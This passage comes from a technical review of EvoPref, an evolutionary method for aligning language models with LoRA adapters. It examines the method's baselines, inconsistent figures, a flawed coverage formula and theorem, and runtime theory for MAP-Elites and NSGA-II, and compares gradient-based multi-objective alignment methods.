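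The paper does not compare the archive with a set of gradient-trained models, which would be a fair comparison. Guo and colleagues could have pooled the 30 models from their 30 runs of ORPO. This would use 30 times the computing budget, but it would show how much coverage comes just from having many models. A fairer test would use a set of models trained within 48 GPU-hours, with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

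One of their figures suggests that such a set could do well. They report that 23% of the archive's adapters lie in regions of score space that no gradient run visited. Gradient runs must then have visited the regions of the other 77%, at least briefly during training, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that gradient methods miss this diversity entirely.

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, show how much the number of tries can matter. They evolved populations of language models by merging existing ones, then tested them on questions about general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A question counted as covered if any model in the set answered it correctly. They compared sets of eight evolved models with two alternatives, on average over four model families:

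| Rival | Lead when any correct answer counts | Lead when the system must pick one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One much larger model, one try | 10.2 points | −0.3 points |
| One ordinary model of the same size, eight tries | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |

The ten-point lead disappears when the evolved models have to agree on an answer. It shrinks to two points against a single small model given the same number of tries, and most of those two points come from one of the four families. Dai and colleagues studied whole models instead of adapters, on questions with right answers, so the numbers may not carry over to EvoPref. But they found only a small advantage for evolution when they used the control that the paper version of EvoPref lacks.

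### The ensemble in the thesis version

The thesis version does include a set of gradient-trained models. Guo trained 28 DPO models that differ only in their random seed, to match EvoPref's 28 adapters, and measured coverage of the 75-cell grid of behaviours:

| Method | Cells covered | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7% | 0.88 |
| 28 DPO models | 54.3% | 0.86 |
| MO-RLHF | 63.8% | 0.85 |
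| Group DPO | 68.4% | 0.84 |
| EvoPref | 81.7% | 0.83 |

MO-RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback with several objectives, and Group DPO is a variant of DPO. Using 28 models instead of one adds 19.6 points, about two-fifths of EvoPref's 47-point lead over a single DPO model. EvoPref still scores 27.4 points higher than the 28-model ensemble, which is the best evidence in either version that the search itself helps.

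The ensemble is a weak baseline, though, because all 28 models learned from the same data with the same objective, which makes them about the least varied set a developer could train. A developer who wanted variety would change the objective from model to model. Guo calls MO-RLHF the strongest non-evolutionary baseline and puts EvoPref's lead over it at 17.9 points, but Group DPO has higher coverage than MO-RLHF, and EvoPref leads Group DPO by 13.3 points.

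The single DPO model covers 26 of the 75 cells, which would be impossible if each adapter occupied one cell, so the cells must hold individual answers or small groups of them. Guo's proof about coverage, however, assumes that moving one adapter changes coverage by at most one cell. If each of the 28 models answers every test prompt once, the ensemble and EvoPref both get 28 times as many chances to reach a new cell as the single model. Sampling the single DPO model 28 times per prompt would remove that advantage.

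EvoPref also has an advantage over all its rivals because its search rewarded adapters for being far apart in the same three-dimensional behaviour space that Guo then used to measure coverage. None of the DPO models had that target. A fairer test would measure the spread of EvoPref's answers using something the search did not use, such as people's judgements of which answers differ.

In the table, mean reward falls each time coverage rises. EvoPref's mean reward is 0.05 lower than the single DPO model's, though its best adapter reaches 0.87. The reward model may score unusual answers too low even though some people would like them, or some of the extra cells may contain worse answers. Guo did not ask people to rate the answers, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

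The figure 47 appears in both versions by coincidence, so neither result confirms the other. In the paper version, the collapse rate is 47% lower than ORPO's (11.0% versus 20.6%). In the thesis version, coverage is 47 percentage points higher than DPO's.

### Figures that do not fit

Several numbers in the paper version are inconsistent with the methods Guo and colleagues describe. With 50 clusters, coverage in any one run has to be a multiple of 2%. The median of 30 runs is the average of the middle two, so it has to be a whole-number percentage. Of the coverage medians in the first table, only ORPO's 70.0% is possible. Guo and colleagues may have averaged several measurements within each run, but they do not mention doing so.

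Ordinary variation between runs is also unlikely to explain the problem described earlier, that about 64 archived adapters cannot fit into 40 cells. For 40 adapters to make up the reported 34% of the archive, it would have to hold about 118 adapters, but Guo and colleagues report 187 ± 23. If the 23 is a standard deviation, 118 is three standard deviations below the mean. Forty cells is also a high estimate, because it includes all ten honesty bands, from almost no TruthfulQA questions right to almost all. If the adapters' honesty scores ran from 0.4 to 0.7, they could occupy only 12 of these cells.

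The honesty scores also conflict with the reported hypervolume of 0.84. Each objective runs from 0 to 1, so a hypervolume measured from zero can't exceed the best score on any objective. At least one adapter would need an honesty score of 0.84 or more, but EvoPref's accuracy on the full TruthfulQA test is 53.3%. Guo and colleagues may have rescaled the scores or measured the hypervolume from a different reference point.

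The standard version of CMA-ES, one of the baselines, tracks how every pair of parameters varies together. For 6.8 million parameters, that takes about 23 trillion numbers, or 93 terabytes at four bytes each, but Guo and colleagues report peak memory use of 24 gigabytes. They must have used a simplified variant or searched a smaller space, and we can't tell how strong the baseline was without knowing which.

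These problems make EvoPref's exact figures hard to rely on, though they don't prove that its coverage gain is wrong. The code and raw results would probably resolve most of them quickly, but the paper has no link to code, and there seems to be no public release or independent replication as of early December 2026.

Guo and colleagues did no human evaluation, which they describe as beyond the scope of the study. They say preliminary experiments with a 13-billion-parameter model showed similar trends, but give no numbers. EvoPref's full results therefore come only from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the model used in the paper version dates from December 2023. Guo and colleagues have tested their related system QD-LLM on larger models, including Llama-3-70B and Mistral-Large, and report higher coverage than QDAIF on them. But QD-LLM evolves soft prompts and stores texts, so these results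 do not show whether evolving adapters works at that size.

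## What can be proved about coverage

The firmest results about coverage come from runtime analysis, the study of how many candidates an evolutionary algorithm must evaluate, on average, to reach a goal. The problems studied are far simpler than tuning a language model. A candidate is usually a string of n bits, and a mutation flips each bit with probability 1/n, so it changes one bit on average. Researchers know every cell or front point in advance, so they can tell exactly when a search has covered them all.

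### Filling every cell

Bossek and Sudholt analyse a simple version of MAP-Elites on strings of n bits, with the number of ones as the only descriptor. A string of 100 bits can have from 0 to 100 ones, so its grid has 101 cells. They prove that the search fills every cell in O(n² log n) evaluations on average, meaning at most a constant times n² log n. This holds for every score function, even a misleading one.

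The proof is short. Suppose the cell for j ones is full and the cell for j − 1 ones is empty. One way to fill the empty cell takes two events:

- The search picks the string with j ones as the parent. At most n + 1 cells are full, so the probability is at least 1/(n + 1).
- The mutation flips one of the j ones and nothing else. The probability is j × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least j/(en).

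Together they have a probability of at least j/(en(n + 1)), so the average wait is at most en(n + 1)/j. Adding up the waits for every j from n down to 1 gives:

en(n + 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets grows like ln n, which accounts for the logarithm. The same argument applies when moving towards more ones, so twice the total is enough to cover the whole grid. For n = 100, that is at most about 285,000 evaluations. Sampling strings at random would take about 10³⁰ evaluations just to find the all-ones string.

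The score does not affect this, because a filled cell never becomes empty and any new occupant has the same number of ones as its predecessor, so it is just as good a starting point for reaching the next cell.

That changes if the cells are wider. Take strings of 99 bits and ten cells, for 0–9 ones, 10–19 ones and so on, and let the score be the number of ones. The occupant of the 10–19 cell soon has 19 ones, the best score available there. To reach the 0–9 cell, a mutation must then remove ten ones at once, which happens about four times in 10¹⁶ mutations. Competition within a wide cell can thus move its occupant away from the border that the search needs to cross. Filling these ten cells takes more than 10¹⁶ evaluations on average, while filling a grid of 100 narrow cells takes fewer than 300,000. Bossek and Sudholt prove that on this score function the time grows exponentially with the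 width of the cells.

### Finding the best solution in every cell

A full map may still hold poor solutions. With n = 100, the cell for strings with 50 ones has about 10²⁹ members. Suppose one of them scores 1 and all the others score 0. MAP-Elites fills the cell quickly, but finding the best string takes exponential time because the other scores don't indicate where it is. A deceptive score, which leads the search away from the best string, can have the same effect. So although the bound on the time to fill every cell holds for all score functions, no similar bound can hold for the time to find the best solution in every cell.

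Filling the cells is enough if the score depends only on the number of ones, because all the strings in a cell are then equally good. Bossek and Sudholt point out that the proof fails if we swap the meaning of zeros and ones at some positions. The problem is essentially the same, but the number of ones no longer determines the score. For adapters on a grid of length and tone, the equivalent assumption would be that all short, blunt adapters are equally good, which is unrealistic because a short, blunt answer can be right or wrong.

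Well-chosen cells can still help a search find good solutions. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that stores as many solutions. In the ordinary algorithm, a child competes with the worst member of the whole population instead of the occupant of its own cell. One test problem is set cover, where the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all of m elements. MAP-Elites gets within a factor of ln m + 1 of the best solution in polynomial time. On some instances, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to get within a factor of 2^(m+1)/m. For 20 elements, those factors are about 4 and about 105,000.

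The advantage comes from mediocre solutions that survive in their own cells and later lead to good ones in other cells. It also depends on the descriptor. Qian and colleagues' other problem is to pick a limited number of items with the highest combined value. The descriptor is the number of items picked, so the search can build a good selection one item at a time. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) studies another problem that suits this approach, finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, which requires a separate best solution for each pair. Nobody knows whether answer length or tone would guide a search for good adapters in a similar way.

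### A similar bound for adapters

The main step of Bossek and Sudholt's proof carries over to adapters if we add an assumption. Suppose that whenever a cell is empty, at least one archived adapter can reach some empty cell by mutation, with a probability of at least p. If j cells are full, the search picks that adapter with probability 1/j, so each evaluation fills a new cell with a probability of at least p/j. Starting from one full cell, the average time to fill all L cells is then at most:

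(1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) / p = L(L − 1) / (2p)

With p = 5%, the nine-cell grid of length and tone takes at most 720 evaluations on average to cover, and the 75-cell grid in the thesis version of EvoPref takes at most 55,500. The thesis version evaluates about 6,400 adapters. That may still be enough, because 55,500 is an upper bound and the real average could be much lower, but a guarantee would require a value for p.

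Developers could estimate p by mutating each archived adapter a few hundred times and counting how many copies land in each cell. p might be zero for some cells, since a grid can include behaviours that no adapter shows. The bound also assumes exact measurements, but an adapter's position is estimated from a sample of prompts, so an adapter can land in a new cell by chance and behave differently on the next sample.

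### NSGA-II with two objectives

For NSGA-II, the usual goal is to cover the Pareto front. In OneMinMax, a standard test problem, the two objectives are to maximize the number of zeros and the number of ones in a bit string of length n. Each additional one means one fewer zero, so no string dominates another and all strings are on the front. The search only has to spread out over the front's n + 1 points.

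Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, cite an earlier guarantee that NSGA-II covers the whole front of this problem in O(Nn log n) evaluations on average if the population size N is at least 4(n + 1). The factor of four comes from crowding distance. When NSGA-II sorts the population by one objective, strings with equal scores form a block. Only the first and last strings in the block have a neighbour with a different score, so that objective adds nothing to the crowding distance of the others. With two objectives, at most four strings at each front point have a positive crowding distance. If the population has room for four strings per point, all of these survive and NSGA-II never loses a point it has found.

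The population does need to be larger than the Pareto front. If it has only as many members as the front has points, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for exponential time, even with two objectives.

The thesis version of EvoPref has two objectives and 32 places, so this argument would work for a front of up to eight points. But its objectives, reward and behavioural distance, can take a huge number of values, so its front could have far more than eight points.

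### Three or more objectives

Zheng and Doerr prove that, with three or more objectives, NSGA-II can miss a constant fraction of the front for exponential time, even if the population is many times larger than the front. Their four-objective problem splits a bit string into two halves and counts the zeros and the ones in each. For a 400-bit string, each half can have 0 to 200 ones, so the front has 201² = 40,401 points.

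But each objective has only 201 possible values, and at most two strings per value get a positive crowding distance from it. With four objectives, at most 2 × 4 × 201 = 1,608 strings therefore have a positive crowding distance. If the population size is 40,401, parents and children together make 80,802 strings, and NSGA-II has to remove half. At least 79,194 of them have a crowding distance of zero, and the algorithm removes about 51% of these at random. A front point that has only one string, with zero crowding distance, disappears about half the time, and a point with two such strings disappears about a quarter of the time. Mutation finds some of the lost points again, but the next selection removes others.

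Making the population a larger constant multiple of the front's size reduces the missing fraction but does not eliminate it. Recomputing crowding distances after each removal helped in the earlier example with eight adapters, but it makes no difference here because removing a string whose distance is zero leaves all the other distances unchanged. Zheng and Doerr prove a similar result for three objectives: the number of zeros in the whole string and the number of ones in each half.

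Doerr, Korkotashvili and Krejca (2024), in *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem*, prove a similar failure for a problem with four or more objectives in which most strings are dominated, so the failure isn't limited to problems in which every string is on the front. As the population reaches the front, it copies points it already has faster than it finds new ones, so random removal begins before the search has covered the front. In their experiments, NSGA-II quickly finds a sizeable share of the front and then stalls, and larger populations stall later. Partial coverage might be enough for a developer who wants a reasonable choice of trade-offs and doesn't need all of them.

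### An isolated point that looks crowded

Random removal is only part of the problem, because crowding distance can also be misleading when no two candidates tie. Zheng and Doerr give an example with five points from the four-objective problem:

| Point | Zeros, first half | Ones, first half | Zeros, second half | Ones, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| W | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
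| X | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| Y | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| Z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

V and W differ by a total of only 4 across the four objectives, and X and Y are similarly close. Z differs from each of the others by a total of 202. If one point has to be removed, it should come from one of the two close pairs.

But crowding distance treats each objective separately. The values in the first column, in order, are 0, 0, 99, 100 and 101. Z's neighbours there are 99 and 101, and the range is 101, so the column contributes 2/101. The other three columns contribute the same:

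crowding distance of Z = 4 × 2/101 = 8/101 ≈ 0.08

Each of the other points gets at least 3.9, so NSGA-II removes Z first.

Z looks crowded because V and W are close to it in the first two columns and X and Y are close in the last two, but none of them is close in all four. This can't happen with two objectives. If no point dominates another, sorting by one objective reverses the order given by the other, so a point has the same neighbours in both lists (ties aside).

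With EvoPref's three objectives, the adapter at risk could be a balanced one. One pair of adapters might match its helpfulness, another pair its harmlessness and a third its honesty. NSGA-II would then treat it as redundant even if no other adapter had a similar balance.

### Two repairs

Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*, change only the last step of selection. When candidates tie on crowding distance, their version keeps similar numbers from each combination of scores instead of choosing at random. This makes a front point with a single string much less likely to be lost when another point has fifty. They prove that this version covers the front in polynomial time on three standard problems with three or more objectives, using a population only slightly larger than the front. The extra computation is small compared with the sorting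 NSGA-II already does.

The tie-breaking rule would not save Z, because no two of the five points have the same scores and Z has the lowest crowding distance. The rule wouldn't help EvoPref much either. Helpfulness is an average of many reward scores, so two adapters will almost never tie exactly on all three objectives. Zheng and Doerr criticise an earlier variant of crowding distance for the same reason, that it matters only when scores repeat.

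*A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) redefines the crowding distance. For each objective, the new version measures how far a point is, across all objectives, from the nearest point that ranks higher on that objective. All other points are at a distance of 202/101 = 2 from Z, so each objective contributes 2 and Z gets 8 instead of 0.08. With this change, NSGA-II also covers the front in polynomial time on standard problems with three or more objectives.

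The new distance takes longer to compute, but for 64 adapters the extra time would be trivial next to the computing time they need to answer prompts. Another option is to switch to SMS-EMOA, which uses hypervolume in place of crowding distance, or NSGA-III, which uses a set of reference points. Both have similar guarantees. In the EvoPref experiments, SMS-EMOA covered more prompt clusters than EvoPref did without its archive. The theory offers one possible reason, though the two systems differ in other ways too.

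### Where EvoPref falls

Guo and colleagues take their theoretical motivation from a more favourable result, in *Why Dominance Is Not Enough* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2025). By their account, it concerns a two-objective problem on which algorithms that rely only on dominance need exponential time, while NSGA-II, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA need only quadratic time because they also use crowding distance, reference points or hypervolume. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024), constructs another problem on which popular algorithms beat GSEMO, a simple method that uses only dominance. Dominance can't help a search choose between two candidates when neither dominates the other, and that choice can greatly affect how long the search takes.

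Guo and colleagues conclude that measures of diversity are essential, but the theorem shows only that dominance alone is far too slow on at least one problem. The ranking reverses on Zheng and Doerr's problem with four or more objectives. There, GSEMO, which keeps one string for every non-dominated combination of scores, covers the front in polynomial time, while NSGA-II with crowding distance does not. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this result, although EvoPref has three objectives.

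The negative theorem concerns only NSGA-II's current population, so it does not apply to EvoPref as a whole, which also has an external archive. If EvoPref's selection drops an adapter, the archive still holds it until another adapter in the same cell dominates it. Random removal is also unlikely to matter much, since exact ties are rare. The problem with Z could still occur when EvoPref chooses parents, because a balanced adapter might stay in the archive but seldom become a parent if it looks crowded.

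Bossek and Sudholt's positive theorem does not apply either. MAP-Elites picks its parents from the archive, so any occupant next to an empty cell can produce a child that fills it. EvoPref picks its parents from the current population, which an adapter next to an empty cell may have left long ago. Such an adapter can then contribute only through crossover, which could move the child a long way from the border. If EvoPref mutated copies of archived adapters instead, the bound for adapters given earlier would apply, subject to its assumption about p. (Its archive rule, which compares adapters by dominance, would not matter, because it never empties a cell.)

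### The formula in the paper version

Guo and colleagues also offer a formula of their own. It concerns "preference modes", which they define as regions around local optima that satisfy different subsets of preferences. If there are k modes, the expected number that the search finds is:

modes found ≥ k × (1 − e^(−μT/(gᵐc)))

Here μ is the population size and T the number of generations, so μT = 32 × 50 = 1,600 adapters. The grid has gᵐ = 10³ = 1,000 cells, and c is the average number of archive cells per mode, which they put at about 4. They state that the formula gives a coverage of about 0.80, consistent with what they observed. With their own values, it gives much less:

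1 − e^(−1,600/(1,000 × 4)) = 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.33

We get 0.80 only if we leave out c, since 1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.80. A coverage of 82.5% is consistent with a lower bound of 33%, but the close agreement that Guo and colleagues report comes from an arithmetic mistake.

The formula also has c in the wrong place. The formula comes from the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. If 1,600 adapters land at random in 1,000 cells, an average of 6.4 land in a mode that occupies four cells. The chance that none do is about e^(−6.4), or 0.2%. A mode with more cells is easier to find, so c should multiply the number of adapters rather than divide it.

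| Treatment of c | Share of modes found |
|---|---|
| Divide by 4, as in the formula | 33% |
| Leave it out, as in the stated result | 80% |
| Multiply by 4, as the argument requires | 99.8% |

The ablations offer another check. If we leave out c, as Guo and colleagues in effect did, and keep 50 generations, the formula matches the default setting but none of the others:

| Setting | Formula without c | Reported coverage |
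|---|---|---|
| Population of 8 | 33% | 75.1% |
| Default | 80% | 82.5% |
| Population of 64 | 96% | 84.2% |
| Grid of 125 cells | over 99.9% | 77.8% |
| Grid of 8,000 cells | 18% | 81.4% |

Two of the reported figures are well below what should be a lower bound. The formula also has no term for crowding distance, so it would give the same coverage with or without crowding distance, but removing it in the experiments lowered coverage by 12.5 points.

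Its central assumption, that adapters land evenly across the grid, conflicts with the reported archive. If 1,600 adapters landed at random in 1,000 equally likely cells, they would fill about 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^1,600) ≈ 798 of them. EvoPref filled 187 on average. Either the adapters can reach few of the cells or they bunched together, and we can't tell which from the number of filled cells.

Even a correct formula would describe coverage of modes, but the experiments measured coverage of 50 prompt clusters. Guo and colleagues set k at about 50 but give no evidence that each cluster corresponds to a mode. This seems unlikely, because they argue that one run of idealised gradient descent finds a single mode, which would be 2% of the clusters if each were a mode, yet a single DPO model covered 67.1% of them.

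Guo and colleagues acknowledge simplifying assumptions, including modes of equal size, and accurately describe their analysis as motivation rather than a formal guarantee. But they also say that the ablation without the archive confirms the theory's prediction. Coverage could drop without the archive even if their formula were wrong, so the drop doesn't support this particular formula.

### The theorem in the thesis version

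Guo presents the bound in the thesis as a theorem. It concerns the gap between the coverage that the search achieves on average and the best coverage possible with unlimited data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ c₁ × √(γ ln(1/δ)/n) + c₂/√μ + c₃ × e^(−λG)

The first term shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows (n = 52,000). It includes γ, which measures how far real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model and which Guo gives as about 0.10. The second term shrinks as the population grows (μ = 32), and the third shrinks as the number of generations grows (G = 200). Guo reports that the theorem predicts a gap of about 0.13 and that the observed gap is 0.133.

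The proof assumes that moving one adapter changes coverage by at most one of the 75 cells. If each adapter covers one cell, the 28 adapters can cover at most 37% of them. The reported coverage is 81.7%, so it must have been counted in another way, and the theorem does not apply to it.

Coverage can depend heavily on the counting rule. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), a sound could by default fill every cell that was empty or held a lower-scoring sound, so the first sound alone gave full coverage. When each sound could compete only for the cell to which a classifier assigned the highest probability, coverage reached 57.4%.

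The second term also gives no useful bound at this population size. The proof first bounds the fraction of cells that the adapters miss by the number of cells divided by the number of adapters, which here is 75/32 ≈ 2.3. Because this is above 1, it doesn't rule out zero coverage. Guo then replaces this bound with c₂/√μ, where c₂ is roughly the square root of the number of cells. If we take the remaining factor as 1, the result is √75/√32 ≈ 1.5, which doesn't rule out zero coverage either. A direct calculation is more informative. If 32 adapters land at random in 75 equally likely cells, they miss (74/75)³² ≈ 65% of them on average.

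The theorem does not specify c₁, c₂, c₃ or λ, so it does not determine a particular gap such as 0.13. With δ = 0.05, the square root in the first term is about 0.0024, and 1/√32 is about 0.18. If c₁ is 1 and the third term is negligible, a gap of 0.13 requires c₂ ≈ 0.72, about a twelfth of the value the proof suggests.

A coverage of 81.7% and an observed gap of 13.3 points imply that the best possible coverage is 95.0%. Guo does not explain how to calculate that optimum or report measuring it, so the agreement between 0.13 and 0.133 does not test the theorem.

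The proof has other weak points:

- **Coverage changes in jumps.** The proof treats coverage as a smooth function of behaviour, so that a tiny change in the reward model causes only a tiny change in coverage. But a tiny change can push an adapter across the edge of a cell, which changes coverage by a whole cell.
- **The front moves.** The third term assumes that NSGA-II approaches a fixed front at a steady exponential rate. But behavioural distance, one of the two objectives, changes whenever the population does. Even with fixed objectives, a small population can miss part of the front for exponential time, as OneMinMax shows.
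- **The comparison with one model leaves out a term.** Guo concludes that a population handles errors in the preference model better than a single model does. This uses only the first term, which vanishes as those errors disappear. The penalty for having a small population remains.

Guo also turns the theorem into a rule for choosing the population size, μ ≥ c₂²/ε², where ε is the gap a developer will accept. For ε = 0.13, the minimum is 31 adapters if c₂ is 0.72 and about 4,400 if c₂ is √75.

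## How evolved populations compare with single-model methods

EvoPref differs from DPO in three ways. It changes adapters by mutation and selection instead of gradients, it uses several objectives instead of one, and it returns many adapters instead of one model. Any of the three could explain a difference in results.

The three choices are independent. Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, evolve a single model to raise a single score. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, use gradients to train one model for several objectives, and Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, use gradients to train eleven models for different trade-offs. With the systems from earlier sections, these fill every combination:

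| Updates | Objectives | One model at the end | Many variants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One | DPO | 28 DPO models with different seeds |
| Gradient | Several | Panacea | ParetoHqD |
| Evolutionary | One | ESSA | QD-LLM |
| Evolutionary | Several | CycleQD | EvoPref |

All the gradient baselines in the paper version of EvoPref belong in the first row with DPO. Guo and colleagues did not test any gradient method with several objectives, so we can't tell from their experiments whether such a method would match EvoPref.

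### Evolution that ends with one model

The evolution strategies that did well on school mathematics use a population at every step but never keep it. Each step works like this:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise, εᵢ, to the weights of each copy.
2. Score every copy. Convert each score to zᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which copy i is above or below the average.
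3. Move the original model towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt, then discard the copies.

new weights = old weights + α × (z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + z_Nε_N) / N

With two copies, the better one has z = 1 and the worse one has z = −1, so the model moves towards the better copy's noise and away from the worse copy's. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses the same rule. Apart from the conversion in step 2, the update estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. Evolution strategies are therefore closer to gradient training than EvoPref is, though they need no backpropagation.

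They can also preserve variety within a single model. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, the average results on six tests, after training on school mathematics, were:

| Model | Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| | GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| | Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.1% | 83.0% |
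| | GRPO | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| | Evolution strategies | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Evolution improved both measures on the Llama model. On the larger Qwen model it changed very little, and first attempts got slightly worse, so some of the variety it seemed to preserve may just reflect weaker training.

The evolved weights moved 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO's did, but resetting most of the smaller changes left accuracy broadly stable. This supports the earlier guess that much of a random mutation has little effect on the answers, which is encouraging for EvoPref too.

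ESSA makes the search much smaller by evolving only part of each adapter. Korotyshova and colleagues first train adapters with gradients on a small set of example solutions. They then break each adapter into directions and their strengths (the singular values), freeze the directions and evolve only the strengths with CMA-ES. EvoPref adapts 64 matrices at rank 16, so with this method it would evolve 64 × 16 = 1,024 strengths instead of 6.8 million numbers. The standard version of CMA-ES would then track about half a million relationships between parameters instead of 23 trillion. However, the search can only rescale directions that gradient training has already found.

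On GSM8K, ESSA passed 80% accuracy in under 25 minutes on eight GPUs, while GRPO needed more than 50 minutes to get close to 80%. The two methods ran on different software, so this is partly a comparison of implementations. Korotyshova and colleagues describe ESSA as an alignment method but tested it only on mathematics, partly to avoid the complications of learned reward models.

### Gradient training for several trade-offs

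Rewarded soups are the simplest gradient rival to an evolved population. The developers start from one model and train a copy for each reward, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They then average the weights:

θ = λ × θ_helpful + (1 − λ) × θ_harmless

Moving λ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of models from only two training runs. However, nobody has trained the models in between, so there is no guarantee that they are good. Zhong and colleagues make this criticism, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, provide evidence for it. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, for matching the prompt, for pleasing people and for rendering text correctly:

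| | Matches the prompt | Predicted human preference | Correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.68 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| Specialist for each reward | 0.93 | 23.4 | 0.93 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.79 | 22.3 | 0.81 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.6 | 0.92 |
| One model, mixed training data | 0.91 | 22.1 | 0.94 |

The soup lost more than half of the specialists' gains on prompt matching and predicted preference. MapReduce LoRA averages earlier and more often. It trains one adapter per reward, merges their average into the base model, and repeats the process from the merged model. With the total number of training steps fixed, ten rounds gave prompt-matching scores about 12% higher than a single round. But one model trained on mixed data did slightly better on two of the three rewards, so separate specialists are not always necessary.

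Chen and colleagues also report that their method improved Llama-2 7B by 43.4% on helpfulness and 136.7% on harmlessness. These percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward would shrink the percentages without changing the model. MapReduce LoRA also beat rewarded soups on both rewards, which is a more useful result.

ParetoHqD skips averaging and trains a separate model for each trade-off, using surprisingly little data:

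1. Score existing answers with a reward model for each objective.
2. Keep the best trade-offs among the answers, using the same sorting into fronts as NSGA-II.
3. For each chosen weighting of the objectives, draw a line through the space of scores and pick the 100 answers closest to it.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model to imitate those answers.
5. Generate new answers with a few of the resulting models, and fine-tune every copy again on the 50 new answers that suit it best.

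Gu and colleagues compared this gradient method with five others on helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from Llama-2 7B. They counted an answer as broken if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words.

| Method | Trade-offs | GPU-hours | Hypervolume | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on weighted sums | 5 | 2,273 | 0.38 | 35% |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 924 | 0.36 | 31% |
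| Mixing the models' word predictions | 11 | 924 | 0.35 | 50% |
| DPO adapted to several objectives | 5 | 514 | 0.51 | 14% |
| Reward scores in the prompt | 11 | 132 | 0.63 | 42% |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 56 | 0.75 | 7% |

The rival methods may have been badly tuned, since most of them broke far more answers than the base model, which broke 19%. Two of them also had only five trade-offs to contribute to their hypervolume. Still, the 56 GPU-hours matter for judging EvoPref, which used 48, because a developer could train eleven deliberately different models with gradients using similar compute, allowing for differences in hardware. Those models would be a much stronger control than the 28 DPO models in the thesis version. Fine-tuning took only about 9 of the 56 hours, so each extra trade-off would take less than one GPU-hour.

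Panacea needs only one adapter. It represents the adapter as a set of directions with adjustable strengths, as ESSA does, but reserves one direction for each objective. The strength of that direction is the user's weight for the objective multiplied by a learned scaling factor. In every training step, Panacea draws random weights for the objectives, inserts them into the adapter and trains the model on the matching combination of objectives. After training, a user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness enters those two numbers. Unlike a rewarded soup, the model has been trained on trade-offs between the extremes. Zhong and colleagues tested it with up to ten objectives.

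Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, combine many adapters in one system, HoE. They take existing models that other developers trained for single objectives, subtract the base model's weights and compress each difference into an adapter. They merge some of these adapters to cover trade-offs between objectives. They train only small routers, which choose a mixture of adapters for each token in each layer. With three objectives on Llama-3.1-8B, HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 tests against 11 other methods.

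Li and colleagues list the number of trained models as zero, but this count leaves out the training of the single-objective models. They also recommend much larger adapters than EvoPref's, with a rank of 256 rather than 16.

### Variety inside one model

A developer may want varied answers without needing a set of models or a way to adjust trade-offs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a reinforcement-learning method that adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. During training, six roles answer the same question. An answer earns a bonus for being far in meaning from the most similar of the other five answers, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Without this condition, the model could earn the bonus with nonsense. The distance objective in the thesis version of EvoPref has this weakness.

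When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on seven general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points, according to the introduction. The abstract gives 10.3%, which would be a smaller gain if it means a relative increase. If a user leaves out the role, the model gives its ordinary answer.

The roles cannot replace adapters with known behaviour, because the bonus requires the six answers to differ on each prompt but doesn't require role 3, for example, to behave the same way on the next prompt. A user who wants short, blunt answers every time may not find a role that gives them.

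EliteReplay combines evolution and gradients. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to write database queries, which a computer can check by running them. Before training, MAP-Elites searches for correct queries that solve the same problem in different ways. The untrained model writes all the candidates. The model then trains with GRPO while also learning to reproduce queries from the archive:

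loss = 0.95 × GRPO loss + 0.05 × archive loss

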